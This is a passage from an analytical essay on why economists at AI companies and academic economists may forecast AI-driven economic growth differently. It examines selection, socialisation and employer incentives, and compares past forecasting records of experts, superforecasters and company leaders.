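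The researchers ran each person's answers through the September model. The median result was growth of 17.1% in 2030 for staff and 5.4% for US adults, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study. Beliefs about time savings contributed more to the gap than any other input. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to narrow the gap, because researchers can measure time savings now.

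Embedded economists seem to have used some independent judgement on this point rather than simply adopting their colleagues' impressions. Cutting a task to a quarter of its usual time is a gain of 1.4 on the model's scale, but the *extreme* scenario assumes only 0.80 by 2030. Staff may have been thinking of the tasks on which AI helps them most, whereas the model needs an average.

The 17.1% growth rate was calculated by a model from the beliefs about AI of 1,093 staff across all departments. The staff were not asked for a growth rate themselves, and the company does not present the figure as its forecast. Sacher and colleagues found that staff and US workers link the automation of their own job to higher unemployment in much the same way, which suggests that they share a view of the labour market. The study could not test whether they agree on how AI affects growth, because it used the same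 model to calculate growth from everyone's answers.

In effect, this is the recipe described above, with capabilities from the insiders and absorption from economists. The swap calculation in the previous section followed the same recipe with different economists. It combined a 60% chance of rapid AI progress with the surveyed economists' growth figures and got 3.0% for the late 2020s. The inputs and years don't match exactly, but most of the gap between 3% and 17% comes from which economists one trusts on absorption, so "trust the economists about the economy" is not yet a usable rule. The surveyed economists gave their impressions, while Korinek and Jones built a model in which very capable, widely used AI leads to very fast growth.

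Research in other fields gives some support to the idea that people who bridge groups judge better. The sociologist Ronald Burt studies brokers, people whose contacts connect groups that otherwise have little to do with each other. For *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (2004), he asked several hundred supply-chain managers at a large American electronics company for an idea to improve their work, and two senior executives rated the ideas. The executives rated brokers' ideas higher and dismissed them less often.

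A high rating from an executive is quite different from an accurate forecast. A company can pick the one good idea and ignore the rest, but a pool of forecasts includes the bad ones too. Also, able managers may build wider networks, in which case the network isn't what makes their ideas good.

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is more relevant here, because Tetlock, a psychologist, scored nearly 300 experts on tens of thousands of predictions about politics and economics. The experts he called foxes, who drew on many ideas and qualified their views, were more accurate than those he called hedgehogs, who explained most things with one big idea. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own speciality. An expert's profession and credentials made little difference to accuracy.

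That last finding is a reason against recruiting by employer. An academic who has never visited an AI company can think like a fox, and an embedded economist can be a hedgehog about either scaling or bottlenecks. When Tetlock asked experts to imagine various futures in detail, foxes found so many of them plausible that the probabilities they assigned added up to well over 100%, and their accuracy fell. Embedded economists build detailed scenarios for a living, so they may be prone to the same error. Even the foxes did worse than simple statistical rules that extended past trends, though such rules would be least useful if the trend broke, which is the case that matters most here.

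### The embedded economists of 2026 and their numbers

Since May 2026, Anthropic has hired Charles Jones from Stanford and Anton Korinek from the University of Virginia, and Google has hired Alexander Imas from the University of Chicago. All three are on leave from their universities, as Tiku reported, and so is Ronnie Chatterji of Duke, OpenAI's chief economist. The other best-known economists at AI companies are McCrory and Curto Millet. Some economists, including Mishkin and Cunningham, have worked at AI companies and left. Cunningham worked at Facebook, Twitter and OpenAI before joining METR to study AI capabilities, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*.

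Their published figures cover most of the range on Cunningham's list.

| Economist and company | Figure | Before or after joining | Kind of number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korinek, Anthropic | 2.8 points a year (with Baily and Brynjolfsson) | Before | Projection |
| Korinek, Anthropic | 18% a year (with Suh) | Before | Output of one scenario |
| Jones, Anthropic | About 0.3 points a year to 2040 (with Tonetti) | Apparently before | Model output, as read by Coey |
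| McCrory, Anthropic | 1.8 points a year, later about 1.0 | After | Extrapolation from usage |
| Korinek, Jones, McCrory and colleagues, Anthropic | 0.4, 3.4 or 13.4 points in 2030 | After | Scenarios without probabilities |
| Imas, Google | Less than 10% growth in the next decade | After | Stated belief |
| Curto Millet, Google | Other people's estimates | After | Citation |

Chatterji does not appear to have published a growth forecast. The table contains very little that can be pooled. Only Imas's entry is a forecast, and it gives an upper limit. Scenarios without probabilities can't be included in an average of forecasts, and neither can a calculation whose authors say it isn't a prediction.

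The before-and-after comparison is also weaker than it looks. Korinek's 18% and 15.4% both describe what would happen if AI became extremely capable, so they don't show a clear rise or fall after the move. Jones's 0.3 and 13.4 points are model outputs too, not evidence of a change of mind.

When embedded economists do state opinions, they often disagree with their employers and each other. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that Imas, an economist at Google, and Ben Moll, an outside academic who commented on a draft of Anthropic's paper, both reject double-digit growth within the next decade, a scenario that Anthropic's economists considered worth modelling.

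In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. In July 2026 McCrory wrote that AI had caused no material rise in unemployment and that none was likely within a year, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude had fared no worse than others, although hiring of young people in such jobs had slowed. McCrory also allowed that growth could become explosive if AI begins to automate innovation. The two forecasts are compatible in principle, since McCrory's covers one year and Amodei's up to five. But they show that people at Anthropic don't all have the same expectations, which slightly eases the concern that embedded economists might share an error.

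An economist inside an AI company doesn't always add an independent forecast. When asked on the podcast in 2025 about AI and growth, Google's chief economist, Curto Millet, cited Goldman Sachs's estimate of a 15% rise in US GDP at full adoption and an optimistic OECD scenario of 10% in a decade. Over ten years, these work out to about 1.4 and 1.0 points a year. A panel that recorded these figures as Google's view would count Goldman Sachs and the OECD twice. Curto Millet also told the host, "I don't comment on the macroeconomy in public", and described a job that includes improving business decisions and dealing with regulators. Many embedded economists probably spend little of their time on forecasts of this kind.

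The same podcast reported a survey of chief economists from many organisations. About 46% expected AI to add up to 5% to world GDP over a decade, and another 35% expected 5% to 10%, so four in five expected at most about one percentage point a year. Most of these economists don't work at AI companies, so working in business alone evidently doesn't raise forecasts to the level of the AI insiders on Cunningham's list.

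### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026, economists inside and outside AI companies signed a joint statement on AI. Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Cunningham and Ajay Agrawal organised it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two of the four have worked at AI companies. The first 200 or so signatories included 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that within days nearly 2,000 people had signed, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right.

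In the four-sentence text, the signatories agree that AI *may* become radically more powerful within ten years and that this *could* transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They expect risks, including large-scale job losses, and opportunities, such as higher living standards. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the subject now and steer AI towards complementing people.

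Acemoglu and Korinek both signed, though Korinek's published growth figures are about 250 times as high as Acemoglu's. Neither had to change a forecast to sign. Someone who gives radical progress a 5% chance can sign the text as honestly as someone who gives it 60%. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution doesn't imply a growth rate, since by most estimates British output per person grew by less than 1% a year for much of that period. The signatories do rule out treating a transformation as practically impossible, as the economist with the thin-tailed prior did in the first section.

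The statement also leaves open what will happen to jobs and what governments should do. When *The Wall Street Journal* asked 16 leading economists about jobs a month earlier, eight expected AI to make no net difference, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). To learn whether the signatories inside the companies differ from those outside, the organisers would have to ask each of them how likely they think radical progress is and how fast the economy would grow if it happened.

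## Do people join a community because of what they already expect?

If embedded economists turned out to expect faster growth than academics do, there would be at least four possible explanations:

- They know more, because they see evidence that outsiders don't.
- They already expected fast growth, which is why they took the job. This is selection.
- They absorbed the expectation from colleagues after arriving. This is socialisation.
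- Their employer or their audience rewards them for saying it.

The same explanations apply to low forecasts from academic economists. Of these, only extra knowledge is a reason to trust a community's forecasts more. The others can bias all its members' forecasts in the same direction, and averaging more forecasts from that community doesn't remove the bias.

### How selection works

Suppose people's expectations of excess growth are normally distributed with a mean of 3 points and a standard deviation of 2. Suppose also that nobody has private information, and that AI companies attract everyone who expects more than 4 points and nobody else.

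The threshold is half a standard deviation above the average, and about 31% of people exceed it. The average and variance of those who join depend on λ, the height of the standard normal curve at the threshold divided by the area to the right of it:

λ = 0.352 / 0.309 = 1.14

members' average = 3 + 2 × 1.14 = 5.3

members' variance = 2² × (1 + 0.5 × 1.14 − 1.14²) = 1.1

| | Share of people | Average expectation | Standard deviation |
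| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 100% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Those who join | 31% | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Those who don't | 69% | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Staff at one of these companies would expect far more growth than outsiders do and would largely agree with each other, even though none of them had learned anything. A visitor could mistake this pattern for expertise.

If the true figure is 3, the errors cancel across the whole population. Sorting gathers people with large positive errors in one community, so their personal errors become a community error that averaging doesn't remove. The average forecast of a thousand such people is still 5.3. Using both communities helps, but weighting them equally gives 3.6 instead of 3.0, because the smaller community counts for too much.

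Selected groups don't always agree so closely. Suppose most people expect little growth and a few expect a great deal, following an exponential curve with an average of 3. If only those above 4 join, members average 7, and their standard deviation is 3, the same as in the whole population. Something similar can happen when the chance of joining rises gradually with expected growth. If few people join, and each extra point of expected growth makes a person about 1.8 times as likely to join, members drawn from the original normal curve average a little over 5 but disagree as much as everyone else. So the wide spread of the AI experts' forecasts in the 2026 survey doesn't rule out selection.

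The survey is evidence against very strict sorting. In the example with the threshold, the difference between those who join and those who don't makes up 58% of the total variance. In the survey, the difference between economists and AI experts made up about 2% of the total variance in forecasts of growth in the late 2040s. But few of those AI experts worked at the leading AI companies, where selection may be stronger.

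### How firms come to share beliefs

In *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, Van den Steen (2010) models three ways a firm's staff can end up thinking alike without anyone intending it.

Managers who have to leave decisions to employees tend to hire people who share their beliefs, because they expect those people to decide well. Applicants also prefer to work where they expect to agree with the decisions. Once hired, employees learn together from experiences that the manager directs. If the manager of an AI company believes in building ever larger models, the staff will see in detail how well larger models work, but much less of how a rival method would have done. Their beliefs converge because of real evidence, but the manager's beliefs determined which evidence they saw.

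In Van den Steen's models, shared beliefs are stronger among more important employees. They are also stronger in older and more successful companies, provided that the manager holds firm views and staff have real decisions to make. The leading AI companies fit most of this description, though they are not old. Shared beliefs can survive staff turnover, so replacing half of a company's economists doesn't necessarily make its views more independent.

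The models also suggest that strong cultures and good performance may go together because success produces shared beliefs, rather than the reverse. If so, an AI company's rapid growth would be poor evidence that its staff are right about the economy.

These are theoretical models, and Van den Steen did not design them for AI companies. Most jobs at those companies don't depend on a view about GDP in 2035. Screening would more plausibly select people for their beliefs about AI progress, and for growth expectations only indirectly, because they accompany those beliefs.

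Sacher and colleagues recently found that only 5% of US workers, but more than half of Anthropic's staff, think that by 2030 AI will be able to do at least four-fifths of their current work. The data don't show what causes this gap. People who already expected this may have been keener to join Anthropic. Staff may also know more about future models, and they hear the idea from colleagues every day. Part of the gap may not be a disagreement, because the question is about each person's own job, and an AI company has many programmers and few nurses.

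### Evidence from older forecasts of AI

Researchers looked for selection in AI forecasts well before the current dispute about growth. *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, uses statements about human-level AI collected by the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each statement, AI Impacts recorded the first year by which the person seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not to exist. It separated researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-like abilities, from other AI researchers.

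| Group | Statements since 2000 | Median year for human-level AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

This is the order we would expect from selection. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that optimists about AI are more likely to enter the field, and that the most optimistic of them are more likely to work on AGI. This sorting would not bias the overall forecast if each group were represented in proportion to its size, but about 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those at AGI researchers.

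AI Impacts concluded that published predictions were probably too early, by something on the order of decades. It took the gaps between groups as an upper limit on the bias. These gaps were about two decades between AGI researchers and AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. It attributed most of the bias to the smaller, selected groups, which the arithmetic above supports. If selection is the only cause, the members' share of the gap equals the share of people who don't join. That is 69% in the example, and it would be 99% if only one person in a hundred joined.

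The upper limit is less certain. If working on AGI taught people how hard it is and made their predicted dates ten years later, selection would have to make those dates 28 years earlier to leave a gap of 18 years. AI Impacts accepts that expertise could push predictions in either direction and is hard to rule out as an explanation.

In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) used the shapes of the forecast distributions to try to work out why AGI researchers expected AI sooner than other AI researchers. About 85% of AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher. If AGI researchers were overoptimistic about their own projects, their curve might be a compressed version of the other researchers' curve. If people who already expected AI early were more likely to become AGI researchers, their curve should look like the early part of that curve. Expertise might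 produce a narrower band or rule out some dates entirely. These patterns would look much alike, and Grace found that all of them roughly fitted the data.

AI has improved so quickly since 2015 that the AGI researchers' early dates now look more accurate than the later ones. Their dates probably reflected some knowledge, not just the tendency of people who already expected AGI soon to join the field, though a group selected that way could also be right by luck.

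Selection also affects who makes public forecasts. Grace noted that people who volunteer public predictions expect human-level AI sooner than people surveyed more randomly. People with unremarkable expectations have little reason to announce them, which may help explain why the AI insiders on Cunningham's list forecast 3 to 30 points of excess growth while the median AI expert in the 2026 survey expected ordinary growth.

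Later surveys tried to reach beyond the enthusiasts. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had published in leading AI venues, whether or not they worked on AGI. They also examined whether some groups were more likely to take part than others. Sampling this way reduces selection into AGI research and into public debate, but everyone in the sample still chose to work on AI.

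The size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers choose people. An older survey by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford suggested little difference between computer scientists and other academics. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave it a 20% chance, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave it 0.12%. Because the participants were chosen this way, the 170-fold gap doesn't measure how far apart the two communities are.

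### Does economics hide the possibility of human-level AI?

Academic economics may also lose some of its most optimistic members. If the people in the first example were economists, and everyone above 4 points left for AI companies, the average among those who stayed would fall from 3.0 to 2.0 even though nobody had changed their mind. The views of the companies' economists and the academics would then seem to have diverged. So far, too few economists have moved for this to explain much, and Imas, who joined Google, rejects the idea of double-digit growth within a decade.

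Who enters the profession could matter more. A student who finds models of steady growth convincing may be more likely to take a doctorate in economics and enjoy it, but that is only a guess.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the stronger claim that training in economics makes people worse at thinking about AGI. Byrnes uses "AGI" to mean a system that could do what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies, doing research, learning new skills and operating robots. The argument has four parts.

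1. Economists divide inputs into labour and capital. AGI runs on machines, so they file it under capital, but in many respects it would behave more like labour.
2. Economists expect markets to settle at a stable price. When a population grows, people find new things to do, so more workers need not make labour less valuable. When factories make more of a product, its cost usually falls. AGI would combine these properties. Making more of it would lower its cost without exhausting the demand for it, so production would keep accelerating.
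3. Economists use GDP to measure change, although a cheap new technology could transform life without adding much to GDP.
4. Economics concentrates on trade that benefits both sides. It has less to say about a powerful newcomer that could take what it wants.

Byrnes thinks these habits make AGI seem incoherent to many economists. They have learned that economies don't behave in certain ways, and AGI would make economies behave in those ways, so they dismiss AGI instead of concluding that the rule might break. Byrnes bases this on personal reading and conversations, some with prominent professors. For example, Byrnes criticises Acemoglu's paper for assuming without discussion that the next ten years will bring no techniques far beyond today's language models.

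Some economists who replied agreed, and one thought colleagues were worse at grasping the consequences of AGI than people chosen at random. Others objected that scepticism about superintelligence is common across universities, so economics training can't be the main cause. Critics also noted that economists routinely study growing economies, where a market can balance today and still change over time. Shortages of chips and electricity could slow the feedback loop. Byrnes replied that producers would find ways round a scarce component, but accepted that computer scientists and soldiers also tend to see AGI as a version of whatever they already study.

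The most important reply was that economists understand the implications of AGI but don't expect AI to become that capable. The 2026 survey is evidence against this, because when economists assumed its rapid scenario, their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was still only 3.5%. They also gave that scenario a 14% chance, which is evidence against Byrnes's claim that they can't see the possibility.

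Training doesn't seem to explain most of those low growth forecasts either. The public, few of whom have studied much economics, forecast 4.5% for the same scenario, and superforecasters forecast 4.0%. Even if economics training accounts for the whole difference between economists and the public, it lowers the median by one percentage point. And Korinek and Jones used standard economic tools to build a model with growth of 15.4%. A better test would be to ask economics students the same questions at the beginning and end of their doctorates.

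### What employers reward

Forecasters can also say something other than what they believe. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, model economists who have identical information but publish different forecasts. Their employers value accuracy, but also the publicity that comes from being exactly right when few others are. For a forecast x, a forecaster's expected pay is

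base pay − s × (μ − x)² + b × P × f(x)/n(x)

μ is the average outcome everyone expects, f(x) is the probability of the outcome x, and n(x) is the number of people who forecast it. P is the value of the publicity, which everyone with the right forecast shares. The employer's priorities determine s, the weight on accuracy, and b, the weight on publicity.

Everyone forecasts μ if only accuracy counts. If only publicity counts, forecasters with the same beliefs publish different forecasts, spread out in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose growth has a 60% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance of being 1% and a 20% chance of being 3%. With ten forecasters, six will say 2%, two will say 1% and two will say 3%. Each then has the same expected share of the prize, because 0.6/6 equals 0.2/2.

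Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of the next year's US growth that 129 organisations gave to the newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who have most to gain from publicity, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points. Forecasters at industrial corporations, who mainly advise their own managers, differed by 0.37 points. The type of employer explained 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus, but less than 1% of the variation in whether they were above or below it.

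This is mildly encouraging for pooling. Some publicity seekers forecast high and others low, so their biases roughly cancel if high and low outcomes are equally likely. In the same data, the consensus was more accurate than 37 of the 38 organisations with long enough records.

Two features of AI growth make such biases less likely to cancel. In the model, forecasters win publicity only by being right, which tempts them into ranges that others have neglected. But nobody can win publicity this year for being right about growth in 2040. Laster and colleagues also mention the "Rolodex hypothesis", which seems closer to the AI debate, in which journalists and businesses keep calling people with extreme views whether or not they turn out to be right.

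AI companies also have a direct interest in what people believe about AI. Laster and colleagues cite Takatoshi Ito (1990), who found that exchange-rate forecasters leaned towards outcomes that would benefit their employers. Laster and colleagues found nothing similar in growth forecasts, but warned that their categories didn't separate firms by how much they gain from strong growth. An economist at an AI company seems closer to Ito's forecasters.

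A forecast of fast growth may help an AI company attract investors, while a forecast of mass unemployment may bring regulation. Yet Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has repeatedly warned about job losses, and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its favour.

### The dispute over OpenAI's research

The best-documented complaint about such incentives comes from Cunningham, who left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises Wired's report on the reasons. In a farewell message to colleagues, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Wired's sources said at least one other team member had also left. Some of the sources thought OpenAI had become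 more reluctant to publish work on harms such as job losses and preferred favourable results, such as a finding that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that it also puts AI into the world and so is "expected to take agency for the outcomes". Rob Friedlander, a spokesperson, denied that the company suppresses research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji as chief economist.

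Neither answer settles the question. A team can publish more papers and still hold back the awkward ones, and Kwon's message suggests that the company's position affects how it handles research. But Cunningham's message described a tension, and the more specific claims come from people Wired didn't name.

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, had already left in October 2024 after finding it hard to publish on every topic that mattered to him. Fortune (2024) reported that the company was disbanding Brundage's team and moving its economic researchers under Chatterji. It also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had once criticised board member Helen Toner for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company.

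Similar claims followed in 2026. Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. Carson declined to name the companies, so outsiders can't check the claim. He chairs a political group backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI firms. Clark has said that Anthropic's research aims to produce better data even when the findings reflect badly on AI. Google said that society needs more research and data.

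If a company did withhold unwelcome results, the effect would be similar to selecting people by what they already expect. Suppose its studies of AI's effect on growth average 3 points with a standard deviation of 2, and it publishes only those above 4. The published studies will average 5.3, even if every researcher is honest. But the allegations are mostly about jobs, and withholding a study of job losses might not raise the company's published growth estimates, since the same technology could replace workers and raise output.

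Incentives can also affect people outside the companies. Stephen Casper, who now teaches at Harvard, told Tiku that most people on Casper's floor at MIT had some idea of one day working for Anthropic. A researcher who hopes for such a job may avoid certain conclusions years before applying. This weakens the comparison between embedded and academic economists, because the companies may influence the academics too.

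### Telling the causes apart

A single survey can't separate the causes, because each can produce the same high average. We would learn more by following the same people over time and asking them in different ways.

| If the cause is | Before joining | After joining | Anonymous answer | After leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Ordinary | Rises with new evidence | Same as public answer | Stays high until the evidence dates |
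| Selection | Already high | Little change | Same as public answer | Little change |
| Socialisation | Ordinary | Drifts towards colleagues | Same as public answer | May drift back |
| Rewards | Ordinary | Rises in public | Lower than public answer | Falls once the reward ends |

Suppose academic economists expect 2 points of excess growth on average and embedded economists publicly forecast 6. Suppose also that records show the embedded economists expected 4.5 before they joined, and that they now give 5.5 anonymously. If forecasts elsewhere haven't changed, selection accounts for 2.5 points of the 4-point gap, and rewards for speaking publicly account for 0.5. The remaining 1 point arose after they joined, either from what they learned or from their colleagues' influence.

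To test whether the embedded economists have learned something or only absorbed their colleagues' attitudes, researchers could ask them to explain their reasons to outsiders. Reasons based on knowledge should persuade people who have no stake in the matter, unless they depend on confidential data. Researchers could also ask for forecasts of things that will be known within months, such as the share of firms using AI. An economist who has only absorbed colleagues' attitudes should do no better on these than one who stayed at a university.

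Each comparison has a weakness. People may raise their forecasts while they are considering a job, so the "before" forecast needs to come from well before the offer. Anonymous answers reveal deliberate exaggeration but not sincere wishful thinking, and Ito's data could not distinguish the two. Economists in a team of ten may also feel that their answers aren't really anonymous.

People who leave are also unusual, since they may leave because they disagree. Former employees may also hold shares or hope to return. Cunningham left OpenAI and still argues that most academic forecasts assume too little progress in AI. This suggests that rewards from OpenAI were not the only reason for that view, but Cunningham is only one person and moved to another organisation that studies AI.

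The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly expert panel could supply some of the missing records, because a member who moves to an AI company would have made forecasts both before and after the move. Probably only a few members will make that move, and the panel would need to keep those who change jobs.

### Can selected forecasts be corrected?

Members' answers contain too little information in practice to work out what the whole population expects, although someone who knows the entry rule could do so in principle. In the first example, members average 5.3 with a standard deviation of 1.0. Suppose instead that the population averages 0 with a standard deviation of 2.8, and everyone above 4 joins. Members again average 5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.1. With a few dozen answers, nobody could tell these two cases apart, although the population averages differ by 3 points.

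The share of people who join would help tell the two populations apart, because it is 31% in the first and 8% in the second. A survey of people who could have joined but didn't would also help. Either way, the correction needs data from outside the community and an entry rule far neater than any real labour market has.

Discounting asks for less. Let k be the share of the members' difference from the population that comes from real knowledge:

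estimate = population average + k × (members' average − population average)

With the first example's numbers, the estimate is 3.0 if k is 0 and 5.3 if k is 1. Someone who thinks half the difference reflects knowledge should expect about 4.1 and allow for uncertainty about k. The before-and-after records described above would narrow the range for k. Until those records exist, choosing k is a matter of judgement, and people in each community will probably choose a value that favours their own side.

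Changes in a community's forecast are easier to interpret than its level. If the same forty people at an AI company raise their average from 5 to 7 points after seeing a new model, selection can't explain the rise, because the membership hasn't changed. They may all be overreacting, but outsiders can ask what they saw in the model that raised their forecasts. The organisers have to track individuals to rule out selection, because if the group grew from forty to eighty, hiring optimists could produce the same rise.

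## Which groups have forecast AI well so far, and did pooling them help?

A community's past forecasts give some idea of how much of its optimism is based on knowledge. Few forecasts of AI-driven growth can be checked yet, but many forecasts of what AI can do and what AI companies earn can be. On those questions, people who work on AI or follow it closely have mostly done better than superforecasters and the public, though nearly everyone underestimated the results.

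### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree on an estimate of each danger, but the groups did not agree, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

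By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The first two columns of the table show the probabilities each group gave to what AI went on to achieve, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The third column averages the two. The last row scores each probability p by its squared distance from certainty, (1 − p)², where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst.

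| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% | 16.1% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 31.8% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 5.5% |
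| Average squared error | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

Pooling the two groups' forecasts barely helped here. The groups' squared errors averaged 0.70, and averaging their probabilities lowered this by less than 1%, because their forecasts were much closer to each other than to the outcome. Using the experts' forecasts alone would have lowered it to 0.58.

But nobody could have known in 2022 that the experts were the better choice. In the same tournament, the superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Because both were too low, their average of $4.00 missed by $3.50, exactly the average of the two groups' misses. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected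 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

The AI and climate experts both expected more from new technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. Some of the AI experts' success may therefore come from a general optimism about technology that happened to suit a field where progress was fast.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and pooling helped. The median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical participant by about one standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the ranking to roughly the top sixth. There was weak evidence that this median beat simply assuming no change, but it didn't beat extending the current trend. Individual forecasters, on the whole, beat neither method.

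For AI growth, the success of trend rules is awkward, because the dispute is largely about which trend to extend.

### Todd's scorecard

More recently, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts from surveys, expert panels, company leaders and his own articles in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

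| Measure | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
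| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The revenue figures are annualised, so they are what the companies would earn in a year at their current rate. Todd made the two benchmark forecasts in or after August 2025 as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and both were above the panel's average. Averaging the panel's forecasts would therefore have been even less accurate than using Todd's.

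The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences predicted when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Murphy and colleagues report that experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel were closer than the surveyed researchers, with a median probability of 60% that AI would solve such a problem or substantially help solve one by 2040. Part of the difference between the two groups may come from how the questions were worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that rewording a question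 can move the median date for an AI milestone by decades.

Todd gives two reasons for the low benchmark forecasts. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether that would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. Todd also treated test scores as if they rose in a straight line. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every six months gives 10% after another year and a half, but doubling every six months gives 32%. (Doubling has to stop as the score approaches 100%.)

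The scorecard is limited as a ranking of communities because it combines forecasts made on different dates, and some of Todd's early numbers weren't formal forecasts. Many of the measures also rise and fall together, since a single better model can raise mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue. A community would therefore look right on all of these measures just by correctly expecting fast progress.

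### Were company leaders only slightly too optimistic?

Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders predict will happen in six months takes six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record for the most prominent public predictions. By September 2026, five of the 11 predictions it follows had reached their deadlines, and only the one about the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. Three of the four failures came from company leaders. Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

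The two verdicts differ partly because they treat late predictions differently. Pass-or-fail grading counts a prediction that comes true three months late the same as one that never comes true. The site also deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, and five is a very small sample. Still, an event that takes 18 months instead of six takes three times as long as predicted, and the same proportional error would make a ten-year forecast 20 years late.

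AI 2027 is a better-documented case of excessive optimism. In this scenario from the AI Futures Project, AI automates its own research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised the estimate to about 75%.

Including such forecasters could have improved a pool. If real progress runs at 75% of the pace in AI 2027, the scenario was a third too fast. If the other forecasters expected progress to be a third slower than it was, the two errors would cancel in an equally weighted average. But the scenario wouldn't have corrected a pool's revenue forecast, because even these unusually optimistic forecasters underestimated revenue, as everyone else did. AI 2027 projected that the largest AI company would have $38 billion of annualised revenue in September 2026,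 when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

### A narrow pool that did well

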